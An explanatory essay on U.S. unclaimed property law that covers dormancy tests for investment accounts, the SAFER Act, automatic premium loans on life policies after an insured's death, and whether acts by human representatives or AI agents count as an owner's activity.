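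Suppose the state receives the investor's shares when they are worth $20,000 and sells them three years later for $24,000. If the shares are worth $30,000 at the end of the fifth year, a claim then entitles her to replacement shares or $30,000. If they are worth $36,000 at the end of the seventh, a claim then brings her $24,000, before accounting for sale costs and dividends. The amount she recovers therefore depends heavily on when she discovers the transfer. California gives owners less time. It must sell the shares after 18 months, and the proceeds go into its general fund.

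Campaigners cite Walter Schramm's case most often. He had invested about $6,000 in Amazon shares, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Investment Company Institute's *ICI Welcomes Bipartisan Sponsors of Bill to Stop States from Seizing Long-Term* (2026) reports that Delaware took the shares and sold them in 2008 for about $8,000, and that they would later have been worth about $100,000. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Retirement nest eggs are in jeopardy. SAFER Act is the answer*, puts his lost growth at $92,000.

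These examples all come from supporters of a change in the law. Few shares have risen as much as Amazon's, so a typical loss would be smaller, and an owner whose shares had fallen since the sale might gain. But in either case, the owner did not choose to sell. Someone who buys shares for retirement has accepted the risk that their price will fall, but not the risk that a state will sell them in a year when she doesn't log in.

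Another Delaware case, *Vial v. Mayrack*, is a proposed class action against the heads of the state's unclaimed property office. The plaintiffs allege that the office took stocks without alerting the rightful owner and eventually returned money that did not account for the stocks' rise in value. A state could meet the first objection by sending owners better letters, but the second would remain as long as the state could sell shares and repay only the sale price.

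### Whether the state owes compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. States have argued that custodial escheat is not a taking because the owner can always claim her property. Federal appeals courts are now divided on that argument.

*Knellinger v. Young* (2025) began when David Knellinger and Robert Storey found property in their names on Colorado's unclaimed property website. Knellinger's was worth between $50 and $249, and Storey's less than $50. According to Colorado Lawyer's 2025 summary of the case, the website did not say what kind of property it was, and neither man had received notice or compensation. They sued instead of filing claims with the state.

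Eid (2025), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, allowed their claim to go forward. Owners do not have to file an administrative claim before they sue if they plausibly allege that the state took custody of their property and used it for public purposes. The court did not find that Colorado had taken anything unconstitutionally. After the case returned to the trial court, a judge again let part of it proceed, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge partially allows challenge to proceed against Colorado unclaimed property program* (2026). The plaintiffs claim to represent 1.6 million people.

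The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Arizona, takes the opposite view. In *Garza v. Woods* (2025), it held that a state does not take unclaimed property while holding it in trust (Snell & Wilmer, *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Viability of Takings Claims Under Arizona's Unclaimed Property Act*). It also reversed part of the lower court's ruling on due process. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Peters*, deals more directly with owners like Schramm. According to Alston & Bird (2026), owners there can recover their property or the proceeds from its sale, but the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court, bars claims for anything more. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

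Even in Colorado, an owner might not recover the growth she missed. *Knellinger* concerns when she can sue and doesn't settle whether a court would value her shares as of the day the state took them, the day it sold them or the day she found out.

### What the states gain and what they return

On 15 April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wrote to the National Association of Unclaimed Property Administrators (NAUPA), which represents the state officials who run these programs. In the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she objects that many states have changed their test for abandonment from returned mail to inactivity, and that many have cut their dormancy periods from five years to three. Together these changes penalise people who buy and hold investments, which she calls a common and often prudent strategy.

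Her letter contrasts the $4.49 billion that states returned to owners in 2024 with the roughly $70 billion that NAUPA estimated they held in 2023. The first figure is about 6 percent of the second, but this ratio compares one year's payments with property accumulated over decades. A state could return nearly all the property it received in a year and still have a low ratio because of its old stock. Some of that stock came without an owner's name, so the state has nobody to return it to.

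Warren asked for answers by 1 May 2026 on which standard each state uses, how switching to an inactivity standard had affected the amounts it collected, and what proportion it had returned over ten years. Those figures would help settle the argument, especially if states counted owners who came forward themselves separately from heirs. NAUPA replied, CBS News reported, that the state programs are "consumer protection programs" without which assets would often stay lost or forgotten.

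A good argument supports that description. A broker that holds a dead investor's shares has no general duty to advertise them and can keep charging fees. Cohen's office raises this concern about forgotten accounts in California. Under the uniform act, the state must publish a searchable list of the owners whose property it holds, so a daughter who has never heard of her mother's broker can search for her mother's name. The commission adds that when nobody can identify the owner, it is better for the public to have the money than for the holder to keep it.

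State governments also have money at stake. Delaware took in more than $600 million of unclaimed property in 2014, and private auditors often search holders' records in return for a share of what they find, usually 10 to 15 percent. One firm earned over $200 million from Delaware in ten years. In her letter, Warren mentions a lawsuit to stop Ohio from using unclaimed funds for a new football stadium. According to the Washington Examiner piece, the Ohio budget lets the state take permanent ownership of the money, which would go further than custodial escheat.

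The investment industry also has a financial interest in its position. Fund companies usually earn fees on the assets they manage, so they lose income when an account goes to the state. A rule that leaves silent accounts where they are protects living investors, but it also lets fund companies keep collecting fees on accounts whose owners will never return.

### The SAFER Act would wait for a death

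The day after Warren sent her letter, Representatives Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced H.R. 8338, the *Safeguarding Americans' Fairly Earned Retirement Act of 2026*, or SAFER Act. The bill would override conflicting state laws. It covers securities, digital assets and investment accounts, but not employee benefit plans under the main federal pension statute.

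The bill forbids a financial institution to hand an individual's assets to a state unless it received confirmation of the owner's death at least three years earlier. It also forbids the transfer if anyone appointed to represent the estate expressed an interest in the asset during those three years. If the asset has another individual owner, the institution needs confirmation of that person's death too. Confirmation can be a death certificate or other legal documents that the institution considers sufficient.

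Under a different rule for companies, trusts and other owners that are not natural persons, the institution may hand over their assets if it has no record of contact with a representative for at least five years. The bill therefore keeps an inactivity standard for owners that cannot die in the ordinary sense, but it does not define "contact" or "representative".

Under this bill, the investor who bought shares in 2021 could stay silent for the rest of her life. The institution must check its records against a government database of deaths only if the owner has reached retirement age, as defined in the tax code. The first check comes five years after its last recorded contact with the owner, and the checks repeat every five years. If the investor died at 50, no check would be due. If an 80-year-old owner died a month after a check, almost five years would pass before the next one, and the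 three-year wait would start only once the institution had confirmed the death. The state could not list that owner's shares for the heirs until about eight years after the death.

A living owner who has moved and forgotten her account fares badly too. Her shares would stay invested, which she may want. But the bill does not itself require the broker to search for her, and the state could not take the shares and publish her name.

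ICI describes the bill as requiring states to confirm genuine abandonment and to preserve investments. The text introduced in April instead restricts the financial institution, and it has no rule about when a state may sell shares it already holds. It also excludes any asset an institution hands over before the bill becomes law, so it would not help Schramm.

In a letter of 23 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other organisations urged the House Financial Services Committee to support the bill, arguing that investments need more protection than cash. Criscuolo and Kashawlic (2026), in *Federal Scrutiny of State Escheat Practices Intensifies*, treat the bill and Warren's letter as signs of the same growing federal concern. In her letter, however, Warren asks for information and does not endorse a death requirement.

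EY (2026) reported on 21 May that the bill was before the Financial Services Committee and still at an early stage. In early September, PolicyRisk's *SAFER Act of 2026* still listed it as introduced.

### Silence, unreachability and death

Much of this dispute comes from using one fact about an owner as evidence of another. An owner is silent if she has not acted and unreachable if messages do not get through to her. She may be both and still be alive. The table applies separate tests for silence, unreachability and death to the same five owners, leaving aside any reply to a final notice.

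| Owner | Three years of inactivity | Returned mail, section 208 | Confirmed death, SAFER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, reads her statements, does nothing | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Not abandoned |
| Alive, has moved, logs in every month | Not abandoned | Not abandoned, because she is active | Not abandoned |
| Alive, has moved and forgotten the shares | Abandoned | Abandoned three years after mail comes back | Not abandoned |
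| Dead, and a relative accepts her mail | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Transfer possible three years after confirmation |
| Dead, and her mail comes back | Abandoned | Abandoned three years after mail comes back | Transfer possible three years after confirmation |

The inactivity standard wrongly treats the satisfied investor's account as abandoned. A returned-mail standard avoids that mistake but misses a dead owner whose relative collects the mail. A death requirement avoids taking shares from living people, but it leaves forgotten accounts with the broker and depends on someone reporting or discovering each death.

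The tests also differ in how much work they require. A broker can measure silence from its own records, but to find out whether an owner is reachable, it has to send something and track what comes back. The result depends on how the message is sent. An e-mail account can go on accepting messages long after its owner has died, so a returned-message rule that relied on e-mail alone would miss many deaths. That is a good reason for section 208 to fall back on postal mail. Proof of death has to come from outside the broker's records. Life insurers have dealt with this problem by matching their customers against death records.

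Lawmakers can combine the tests, and the combination determines which mistakes become more common. Illinois acts on either inactivity or returned mail, so it finds more missing owners but also takes more shares from people who have only been quiet. The uniform act is more cautious with tax-deferred retirement accounts. Their three-year period cannot start until mail has been returned and either the owner has reached 70½ or, in some cases, two years have passed since the holder confirmed the owner's death. A 40-year-old worker who moves and forgets a retirement account therefore keeps it invested for decades, though she may never find it again.

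The operator of an AI agent may be silent for much the same reason as the satisfied investor. Someone whose agent sorts her invoices correctly every night has little reason to log in, and the better it works, the longer she may stay away. A hosting company that treated silence as proof that an agent had no operator would therefore tend to stop the most reliable agents. It could send her a message and wait for an answer, as section 208 requires for paperless accounts, but most hosts would have no postal address to try if she didn't reply. If the company then paused the agent, she could restart it when she noticed. Deleting the agent and its data would be closer to selling the shares, because a later reply could not undo it.

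## A life insurance policy that pays its own premiums

Shares stay in an account without any further payment from their owner, but a life insurance policy usually needs regular premiums. Many policies include an automatic premium loan provision, which delays a lapse if premiums stop because the owner has died. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Standard Policy Provisions and Optional Riders* explains that the insurer collects an overdue premium by lending the owner the money, which keeps the policy in force without anyone having to act. The loan is secured on the policy's cash value, the sum the owner would receive if she gave the policy up.

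The provision is meant to help an owner who forgets a payment or is short of money. She keeps her full cover and can start paying again without proving she is in good health (IMMS's *Automatic Premium Loans*). In most cases the owner has to choose the provision, but in Florida, if the application form offers it, the law treats her as having chosen it unless she opts out (Florida Statutes' *Life insurance automatic policy loan provision*). The loans may then continue for years without her ever having consciously chosen them, which makes them weaker evidence of her wishes than a bank customer's standing authorization.

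### Eleven premiums after a death

Suppose a woman born on 4 May 1942 insures her life for $50,000, payable to her daughter. The premium is $1,200, due every 1 January. The cash value is $20,000, and the insurer charges 6 percent a year on loans. She pays in January 2014 and dies on 10 March. Her daughter has never heard of the policy, and nobody tells the insurer about the death.

On 1 January 2015 no payment arrives, so the insurer lends $1,200. A year later the debt has grown to $1,272, and the insurer adds another $1,200. If the cash value stays constant, the debt after *n* loans is

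1,200 × (1.06ⁿ − 1) / 0.06 = 20,000 × (1.06ⁿ − 1).

The cash value covers this as long as 1.06ⁿ is no more than 2, which holds for up to eleven loans.

| Premium due on 1 January | Loan number | Debt after the loan | Debt a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | $1,200 | $1,272 |
| 2019 | 5 | $6,765 | $7,170 |
| 2024 | 10 | $15,817 | $16,766 |
| 2025 | 11 | $17,966 | $19,044 |

On 1 January 2026 only $956 of the cash value is available, too little for a twelfth premium, so the policy lapses after a grace period of at least 31 days. The insurer's records then show eleven years of premiums and no sign of a death.

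A real policy would probably last longer, because each premium the insurer lends also adds to the cash value, as IMMS notes. Some owners who stop paying instead convert their cash value into a smaller policy that needs no more premiums, so there is no missed payment for anyone to notice.

### Whether a loan counts as a premium

If a loan had the same legal effect as an ordinary premium, the insurer could argue that the policy was still in force in 2025 and that it owed the daughter nothing. It could also argue that each payment was an indication of interest and restarted the dormancy period.

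The argument that nothing is owed fails under section 210(e) of the uniform act. If the insured person dies before the loans have used up the cash value, the loans do not prevent the policy from maturing, or becoming payable. The daughter's benefit therefore fell due in March 2014, and the lapse in 2026 does not cancel it. If her mother had stopped paying in 2015 but lived until March 2026, the policy would have lapsed before she died, and the daughter would have received nothing.

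Delaware's statute also deals expressly with the dormancy period. Under section 1136(d), in the copy CounselStack publishes, an automatic premium loan "is not an indication of the insured's interest in the policy". The Uniform Law Commission included no such sentence. It made the item on premium payments "subject to" section 210(e) and left readers to infer that a loan does not qualify. That is the better reading, because an indication of interest has to come from the apparent owner, and the insurer makes the loan on its own.

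A premium that the owner pays counts as owner activity in both texts. An owner who mails a check every January shows that she knows about the policy and wants to keep it. Neither text distinguishes her check from payments that her bank makes under a standing authorization, which could continue after her death. But the bank's payments come from outside the policy, so an executor who closed the bank account would stop them and might ask what they were for. Settling the estate would not interrupt the loans.

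It is less clear how much the daughter should receive. Policy loans normally reduce the death benefit, so the insurer might try to deduct $19,044 and pay her $30,956. Section 210(e) does not address the deduction, but the daughter would have a strong argument against it, since all eleven loans paid for insurance on someone who was already dead.

### Why the evidence has to come from outside

The insurer makes the same loans whether the owner has died or decided to stop paying. The missed premium in January 2015 was some evidence that something had happened to her, but the loan removed the insurer's usual reason to ask. Property that sustains itself from its own value gives no evidence about its owner, and neither would an AI agent that earned its own running costs. The law therefore has to rely on outside evidence, which for life insurance means evidence of death, as it would for investment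 accounts under the SAFER Act.

Under the uniform act, the three-year dormancy period for a life policy starts when the insurer learns of the insured person's death. If the insurer never learns of it, the period starts when the insured person would have reached the "limiting age", the highest age in the mortality table behind the policy's reserve. *Unclaimed Life Insurance Benefits Update* (Bridgeland, 2026), a consumer advocate's presentation to state legislators, gives that age as 100. In the example, the law would then presume the benefit abandoned on 4 May 2045, 31 years after the death. Until then the insurer keeps the money, which gives it little reason to look for the family.

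NAUPA's *Resolution Supporting the Importance of Ensuring That Unclaimed Property Laws* repeats a recommendation that the period start on the date of death, with the limiting age only as a fallback. The drafters did not adopt it. Under that rule, the three-year period for the daughter's benefit would have ended on 10 March 2017. That date protects her only if someone discovers the death, since an insurer cannot report a benefit it does not know it owes.

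### Insurers that already had the evidence

The Social Security Administration compiles reported deaths in its Death Master File, which it licensed to insurers for years. In July 2008, California's state controller, John Chiang, began auditing 21 insurance companies. His office found that insurers collected premiums from the reserves of dead customers' policies and cancelled the policies when the reserves ran out.

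Lake County News' *State controller reaches settlement with insurer John Hancock* reproduces an example from his office. John Hancock issued a policy in 1963 to a person who died on 20 April 1999, and kept collecting premiums from the policy's reserves until it cancelled the policy on 1 January 2009. The announcement describes this as seven years of premiums, although the dates of death and cancellation are almost ten years apart. The file recorded no attempt to find the owner before the policy lapsed.

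Some insurers already had access to information about these deaths. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Unclaimed Life Insurance Benefits Payout to Beneficiaries* (2018), MetLife used the Death Master File to stop annuities, which pay customers a regular income, but not to identify life insurance customers who had died. Both practices saved the company money. ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, argues in *Life Insurance, Unclaimed Property* that using the file to prevent fraud should not be compared with using it to help beneficiaries. The tasks do differ, because paying a death benefit involves finding another person, but that does not justify charging premiums to someone the company knows is dead.

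John Hancock settled with Chiang in April 2011, agreeing to restore more than 6,400 accounts, cooperate in returning over $20 million and pay 3 percent compound interest. Prudential agreed in February 2012 to pay $17 million to the participating states. *MetLife to Pay States $500 Million in ‘Death Master’ Probe* (Insurance Journal, 2012) reported that MetLife agreed in April to pay state insurance departments $40 million and restore the full value of any account it had improperly drawn down. The $500 million in the title was Chiang's estimate of the benefits MetLife would pay. MetLife expected about $438 million over 17 years, according to Life Insurance International. In November 2012 John Hancock agreed to pay a group of states another $13.3 million.

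MetLife argued that the problem affected few policies. It said it had paid about $12 billion in life insurance claims in 2011 and that beneficiaries had submitted 99 percent of them (Los Angeles Times' *MetLife agrees to multistate settlement over death benefit claims* (2012)). If the remaining 1 percent were of average size, they would be worth about $120 million a year. The true figure was probably lower, since forgotten policies are often small. Bridgeland describes an insurer that checked a million policies in 2010, identified 5,600 deaths and was left with 263 policies worth an average of $3,612.

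By August 2018, 27 insurers had settled with state insurance regulators and had paid beneficiaries over $9.7 billion, the California Department of Insurance reports. Examiners had started with the 40 largest life insurance groups and found only four in compliance. State unclaimed property offices received $33 million, which suggests that insurers could find most beneficiaries once they looked. *The Role of Life Insurance Benefits in Unclaimed Property* (Hudson, 2024) puts the states' amount at $820 million, which is still less than a tenth of what beneficiaries received. The department's total covers many kinds of unpaid benefits, so it does not measure the harm from premium loans alone.

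In 2020, MetLife agreed to pay $84 million to settle shareholders' claim that it had understated what it owed on dead customers' policies (Hilton, 2020, *MetLife Agrees To Pay $84M In 'Death Master File' Settlement*).

### What counts as knowledge of death

Section 211 of the uniform act lists five ways in which an insurer comes to know of a death.

1. It receives a death certificate or a court order that determines that the person has died.
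2. It confirms the death through checks that state insurance law requires.
3. It compares a death file with its customers' names "for any purpose", finds a match and confirms the death.
4. A state examiner makes the comparison and finds a match, and the insurer confirms the death.
5. A relative, beneficiary, policy owner, executor or state official reports the death, and the insurer confirms it.

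The words "for any purpose" mean that an insurer cannot search its life policies to detect fraud and then ignore the deaths it finds. But the Uniform Law Commission notes in its comments that the act does not require an insurer to search. An insurer could apparently still check only its annuity customers, and it would then learn nothing about the woman in the example unless she also had an annuity.

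Some states' insurance laws require insurers to check whether the people they insure have died. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers, has a template for such laws, the *Model Unclaimed Life Insurance Benefits Act* (2024). It requires an insurer to compare its policies in force with the full death file once, and then with the file's updates at least every six months. A match requires the same Social Security number, or the same name and date of birth.

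The insurer then has 90 days to make a documented, good-faith effort to confirm the death from other records. If a benefit is due, it must also try to find the beneficiaries and send them claim forms. The model act does not specify which records are enough to confirm a death. Another statute on CounselStack, worded much like section 211, gives a match more weight by presuming that the person is dead unless the insurer has substantial evidence that she is alive, such as contact with her.

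A match makes the insurer investigate, but a beneficiary still needs proof to make a claim, so the daughter may have to supply a death certificate. This limits the harm from a false match, since a living customer is more likely to receive an inquiry than to lose her policy.

In the example, the loans would keep the policy in force long enough for more than 20 of these searches. After the lapse in 2026, NCOIL's rule would no longer cover the policy. NAUPA wants insurers to make one search that includes policies lapsed in the previous 15 years. That would give the daughter another chance, though insurers have resisted applying new search duties to old policies.

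### Partial matches and missing deaths

Suppose the insurer's records show Margaret Reed, born on 4 May 1942, with an incomplete Social Security number, and the death file lists Peggy Reed, born on 5 April 1942. An exact comparison would miss her because of the nickname and the swapped day and month. NCOIL requires procedures for both problems, and for maiden names, compound names and incomplete Social Security numbers. Looser matching finds more deaths but also flags more living people, whom the insurer must rule out. Hudson reports that these "fuzzy matches" were among the most contentious issues when insurance regulators considered a model law of their own.

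Even the best matching misses deaths that are not in the file. *CenSoc*, a project that links American death records for research, describes the file as at least 95 percent complete for 1975 to 2005 and much less complete outside those years. In 2011 the Social Security Administration removed 4.2 million records that had come from the states, and a 2013 federal law restricted access further. Bridgeland puts coverage at about 95 percent in 2010 and 16 percent today. His 2010 figure fits poorly with *CenSoc*'s description, and the 16 percent comes from advocates who want better searches, but both sources describe a steep decline.

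This decline makes a search that finds no match much weaker evidence that the customer is alive. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a silent customer has died. If the file contains 95 percent of deaths, a search with no match lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If the file contains 16 percent, the chance falls only to about 46 percent. Repeating the search every six months can catch deaths that are added to the file late, but not deaths that are never added.

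Other records could fill some of the gaps. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* compared the federal file with the records of two health systems and found that many deaths appeared in only one of the three sources. Bridgeland estimates that obituaries could provide 67 percent of the death data insurers need, but says that a system to track some 40,000 news outlets would cost too much for any one company. Section 211 gives insurers little reason to look beyond the federal file, because it accepts any database "at least as comprehensive" as that file, a standard that has become easier to meet as the file has become less complete.

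A hosting company would also need identifying details to check whether an AI agent's operator had died. An insurer usually has a customer's full name and date of birth, but a host may have only an e-mail address and a payment card. Even a complete death file would not help if the operator was a company, or a living person who had forgotten the agent.

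## An account operated by a representative, human or software

Many people let someone else manage their money, such as a financial adviser who places their trades or a son who pays their bills, and some now use an AI agent. Such an account can be active even if the owner never touches it. The person or software managing it chooses each transaction, so the activity isn't automatic like a monthly transfer.

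### The presumption in section 210(c)

Under section 210(c) of the uniform act, an action by an agent or other representative "is presumed to be an action on behalf of the apparent owner". Here "agent" has its older legal meaning of a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The Uniform Law Commission comments that an owner can therefore show interest in the property through a representative.

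The presumption does not cover a holder that acts as the owner's agent. If an investor's independent adviser logs in to her brokerage account and sells some of her shares, the law presumes that he does so on her behalf. If she has instead asked the broker to manage the account, and one of its employees makes the same sale, the law makes no such presumption. The commission gives no reason for the difference, but a holder that could restart the dormancy period with its own trades might never have to hand over any property. An independent adviser may also earn fees from the account, but he would normally speak to his client from time to time.

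Section 210(d) deals with people who contact the owner without acting for the holder. If a friend writes to remind the owner of an old savings account, the letter is not an indication of interest. If the owner writes back that she knows about the account and is keeping it for her grandchildren, the exchange can count as one, because it is a record of her knowledge.

Subsection (c) requires no such record, so an adviser with full discretion could trade for years after his client had forgotten the account.

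For children's accounts, the act hardly relies on the owner's awareness. Section 204 covers property that an adult custodian manages for a minor. The holder writes to the custodian, and the three-year period starts only after mail to the custodian has come back and the date has passed on which the custodian must transfer the property to the child, usually at 18 or 21. The custodian stands in for the owner only until that date, while Section 210(c) sets no such date for other representatives.

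### An adviser, a son and an executor

Suppose a woman has $40,000 in a savings account governed by the uniform act, with a three-year dormancy period. She has an independent adviser, and her son holds a power of attorney, which authorizes him to act for her. In June 2024 a stroke leaves her permanently unable to manage her money, and she dies on 5 January 2026.

| Date | Event | Does it count? | Earliest presumed abandonment |
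|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2023 | She logs in | Yes | 1 February 2026 |
| 1 March 2024 | Her adviser telephones the bank, which records the call | Yes, presumed to be on her behalf | 1 March 2027 |
| 10 September 2024 | Her son pays her nursing home | Yes, if his authority survived her stroke | 10 September 2027 |
| 8 January 2026 | Her son, who has not heard of her death, pays another bill | Arguably | 8 January 2029 |
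| 20 January 2026 | Her son, who now knows, withdraws $500 | It should not | 8 January 2029 |
| 14 April 2026 | Her executor writes to the bank | Probably, as "other representative" | 14 April 2029 |

Whether the son's payments count as owner activity depends on when his authority ended. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, a principal's death ends her agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Her loss of capacity also ends his authority once he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the *Restatement*'s explanation that a principal's right of control presupposes that she can still assess the agent's work, instruct him and end the relationship.

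A durable power of attorney is an exception to the rule on capacity because it continues after the principal can no longer supervise her agent, which is when many families need it most. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006 makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. Even a durable power ends at death, but the statute protects an agent who continues to act in good faith without actual knowledge of the death. The son's payment on 8 January would therefore bind her estate. By 20 January he had no authority to withdraw anything, though the bank would see the same login on both days.

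The executor's authority comes from the will and the probate court. Section 210, unlike the Illinois rule, does not mention executors, so the effect of the letter depends on the words "other representative".

These rules make the presumption in section 210(c) more reliable than it first appears. An adviser or relative usually hears of a death and must then stop acting. Suppose an adviser has a 90 percent chance of learning of a client's death within a year, and always stops trading when he does. If nobody else has heard from the client for a year, the adviser is about ten times as likely to still be trading if she is alive as if she died at the start of that year. The 90 percent is invented, and the figure would be much lower for an adviser who rarely calls his clients. But his trading is evidence that she is alive only because he would probably have learned of her death, and a program may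 have no way to learn of it.

### Whether software can be a representative

Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because agency requires both sides to consent and software can't consent. The threat of liability also doesn't discipline a program as it does a human agent. If they are right, an AI agent is probably not an "agent or other representative" under section 210(c), and the presumption does not apply to its acts.

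According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. The act has rules for an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to initiate or answer transactions independently. The drafters explain in their comments that such a program is a tool, and that the law attributes its actions to the person using it. If a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the company has placed the order. On this view, a customer whose AI agent logs in to her bank has logged in herself, not through a representative.

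But the electronic transactions rules determine whom a transaction binds, which is a separate issue from whether an owner has shown interest in her property. Under the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did, whereas an indication of interest under unclaimed property law has to show awareness. The electronic transactions act also allows for this difference, since the effect of a record attributed to someone depends on its context and on other law. A bank could therefore hold a customer to a payment that her agent made last night without treating the payment as an indication of her interest in the account.

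The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to adapt the definition. That would help decide who pays for an agent's mistakes, but it would not provide a representative who can receive notice, which the rules on death and incapacity presuppose. An AI agent will not register its user's death unless somebody tells it or has built in a way for it to find out.

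### Programs that log in as the customer

Budgeting apps raised this problem before AI agents did. Many get a customer's balances and transactions from data aggregators, some of which have logged in to her bank accounts with her own username and password. The uniform act counts access to an account as activity if the owner directs it. She arguably directed every later login when she signed up, in which case an app she no longer opens could keep a forgotten account active. Section 206, which covers stored-value cards such as prepaid cards, is more explicit. A review of the balance "by or on behalf of the apparent owner" restarts the three-year period, and a nightly check by an app seems to qualify.

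Illinois would probably reject these logins, because the treasurer's rule excludes automatic administrative activity as well as automatic payments. But the rule also repeats the presumption in favour of representatives, and it does not specify which provision governs a program that acts for the owner. A bank also cannot easily apply the exclusion if it sees only a correct password.

AI agents make the owner-activity test harder to apply because they make choices. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov imagines a customer who tells her AI assistant to check her current account every day and move anything over $2,000 into savings. That is close to a standing authorization, so the uniform act would probably count each transfer as owner activity. He also imagines an assistant that looks for cheaper credit cards and moves her balances to them. This assistant decides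 which card to use and when, so its transfers are harder to call automatic, but the customer hasn't initiated them either. Iowa's definition handles this case better than Illinois's because it excludes any action the owner does not initiate, whether or not it is automatic.

Gorelov, a consultant, wants banks to verify who owns each agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether its actions leave a trail. He suggests that rules against money laundering might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. His proposal, which is not an existing bank's policy, would establish whose agent it is but not whether the customer is still alive. He also proposes continuous monitoring of the agent's performance, compliance and integrity, but a dead customer's agent could pass on all three.

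### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would give such agents a formal status. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user expressly authorizes to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. The authorization must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition includes personal finance services, so it might cover the biggest banks' apps. The agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade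 Commission (FTC), and someone who runs an agent for herself counts as its provider.

Several provisions of the bill would help a platform tell a user from her agent. Platforms would have to offer agents a separate interface, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and for credentials proving that a user has delegated authority to it. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express and specific permission. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform to be the user.

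The draft has no rule for a user who dies or loses capacity. A user can revoke her authorization at any time, and the FTC must ensure that doing so is easy, but the authorization does not lapse if she does nothing. A platform may cut off an agent if its provider has not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity, if it fails the platform's security standards, or if the user has withdrawn her consent. None of these grounds covers a compliant agent whose user has died. The agent must also keep real-time records of what it does and provide them to the user on request, but a user who has died cannot request them.

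The law firm notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user. Even if Congress settled that, a platform would still need a rule on whether the agent's activity shows that the user is present.

### How a running agent proves its own operator

Suppose a hosting company applies the legal test, by analogy, to the AI agents on its servers. It sets a dormancy period of three years, restarts the period whenever the operator shows interest in the agent, and counts the agent's acts as the operator's. If the operator dies in 2027 and the agent runs every night until 2040, the company cannot presume the agent abandoned until 2043.

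Under this rule, the period can end only after the agent has done nothing for three years. By then there is no operator-less agent left to find, because the term covers only agents that still run. The one exception would be an agent that waits more than three years between runs. The test is circular because it treats the agent's activity as proof that an operator exists, which is what is in doubt.

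A person's responsibility for an agent she set going does not depend on the dormancy period. The company can charge last night's computing to her account, and hold her or her estate liable for any damage, while its records show no contact from her since 2027. The agent's acts therefore don't have to be counted as hers to stop her from disowning it.

### Leaving out the agent's own acts

The simplest fix is to follow Illinois and Iowa and ignore everything the agent does. The company would count only the operator's own actions, such as changing the agent's instructions or logging in to the hosting account. The company would need separate credentials for the operator and the agent to apply this rule. The rule wouldn't work if the agent could use the operator's password or worked through her browser.

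The rule also treats some attentive operators as inactive. Suppose a woman tells her agent to pay an invoice, and it pays a minute later. Her instruction is a fresh act, but she may have typed it into a chat app that the bank cannot see. The bank sees only the payment and ignores it because it came from the agent. Even if she instructed her agent every day, the bank would still consider her inactive.

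### Treating the agent like the holder

The exception in section 210(c) suggests a milder rule, because it denies the holder the benefit of the presumption but still lets a broker's trade count if a record shows that the customer ordered it. An AI agent's acts could likewise count only when something connects them to a recent instruction from the operator. The 9:01 payment would count if a record that the agent could not have produced itself showed the 9:00 instruction, but a payment that the agent chose under a goal she set three years ago would not count.

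An AI agent most resembles a holder when it controls its operator's money, for instance through a cryptocurrency wallet, because its transactions then come from the same source that controls the property. An agent that only has access to a bank account looks more like the independent adviser, whose acts receive the presumption. The better reason to deny this agent the presumption is that, unlike the adviser, it may have no way of learning that its principal has died. If a broker's own AI assistant sells a customer's shares, the exception should apply as written, because the broker is acting as the customer's agent through its software.

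The hosting company also has a conflict of interest. It earns fees while the agent runs, so it has little reason to look closely at a record that seems to come from the operator.

Section 204 suggests a way to reduce the number of records the company must examine. An operator's authorization of her agent could expire after a year, just as a custodian's role ends on a fixed date, and she would have to renew it herself. The standards envisioned in the AI AGENT Act could allow for an expiring credential, though the draft does not require one. Renewing would count as an indication of interest, and a missed renewal would prompt the company to look for her.

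### The agent that answers its operator's mail

Any attempt to contact the operator fails if the agent replies for her. Suppose the paperless investor whose broker had to e-mail her by 3 May 2023 had given an AI agent access to her mailbox and told it to handle routine messages, and then died in April. The broker e-mails on 2 May to ask whether she is still interested in her shares, and the agent replies within a minute that she is.

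If the broker takes this as her response, section 208 does not require it to post a letter. With no letter to be returned, the three-year period never starts. The reply may also count as a written communication from the owner, the first indication of interest listed in section 210(b). Two years later the broker writes again, and the agent answers again. The agent need not be deceptive, because its answer would have been correct in March and the mailbox contains nothing to show that this has changed.

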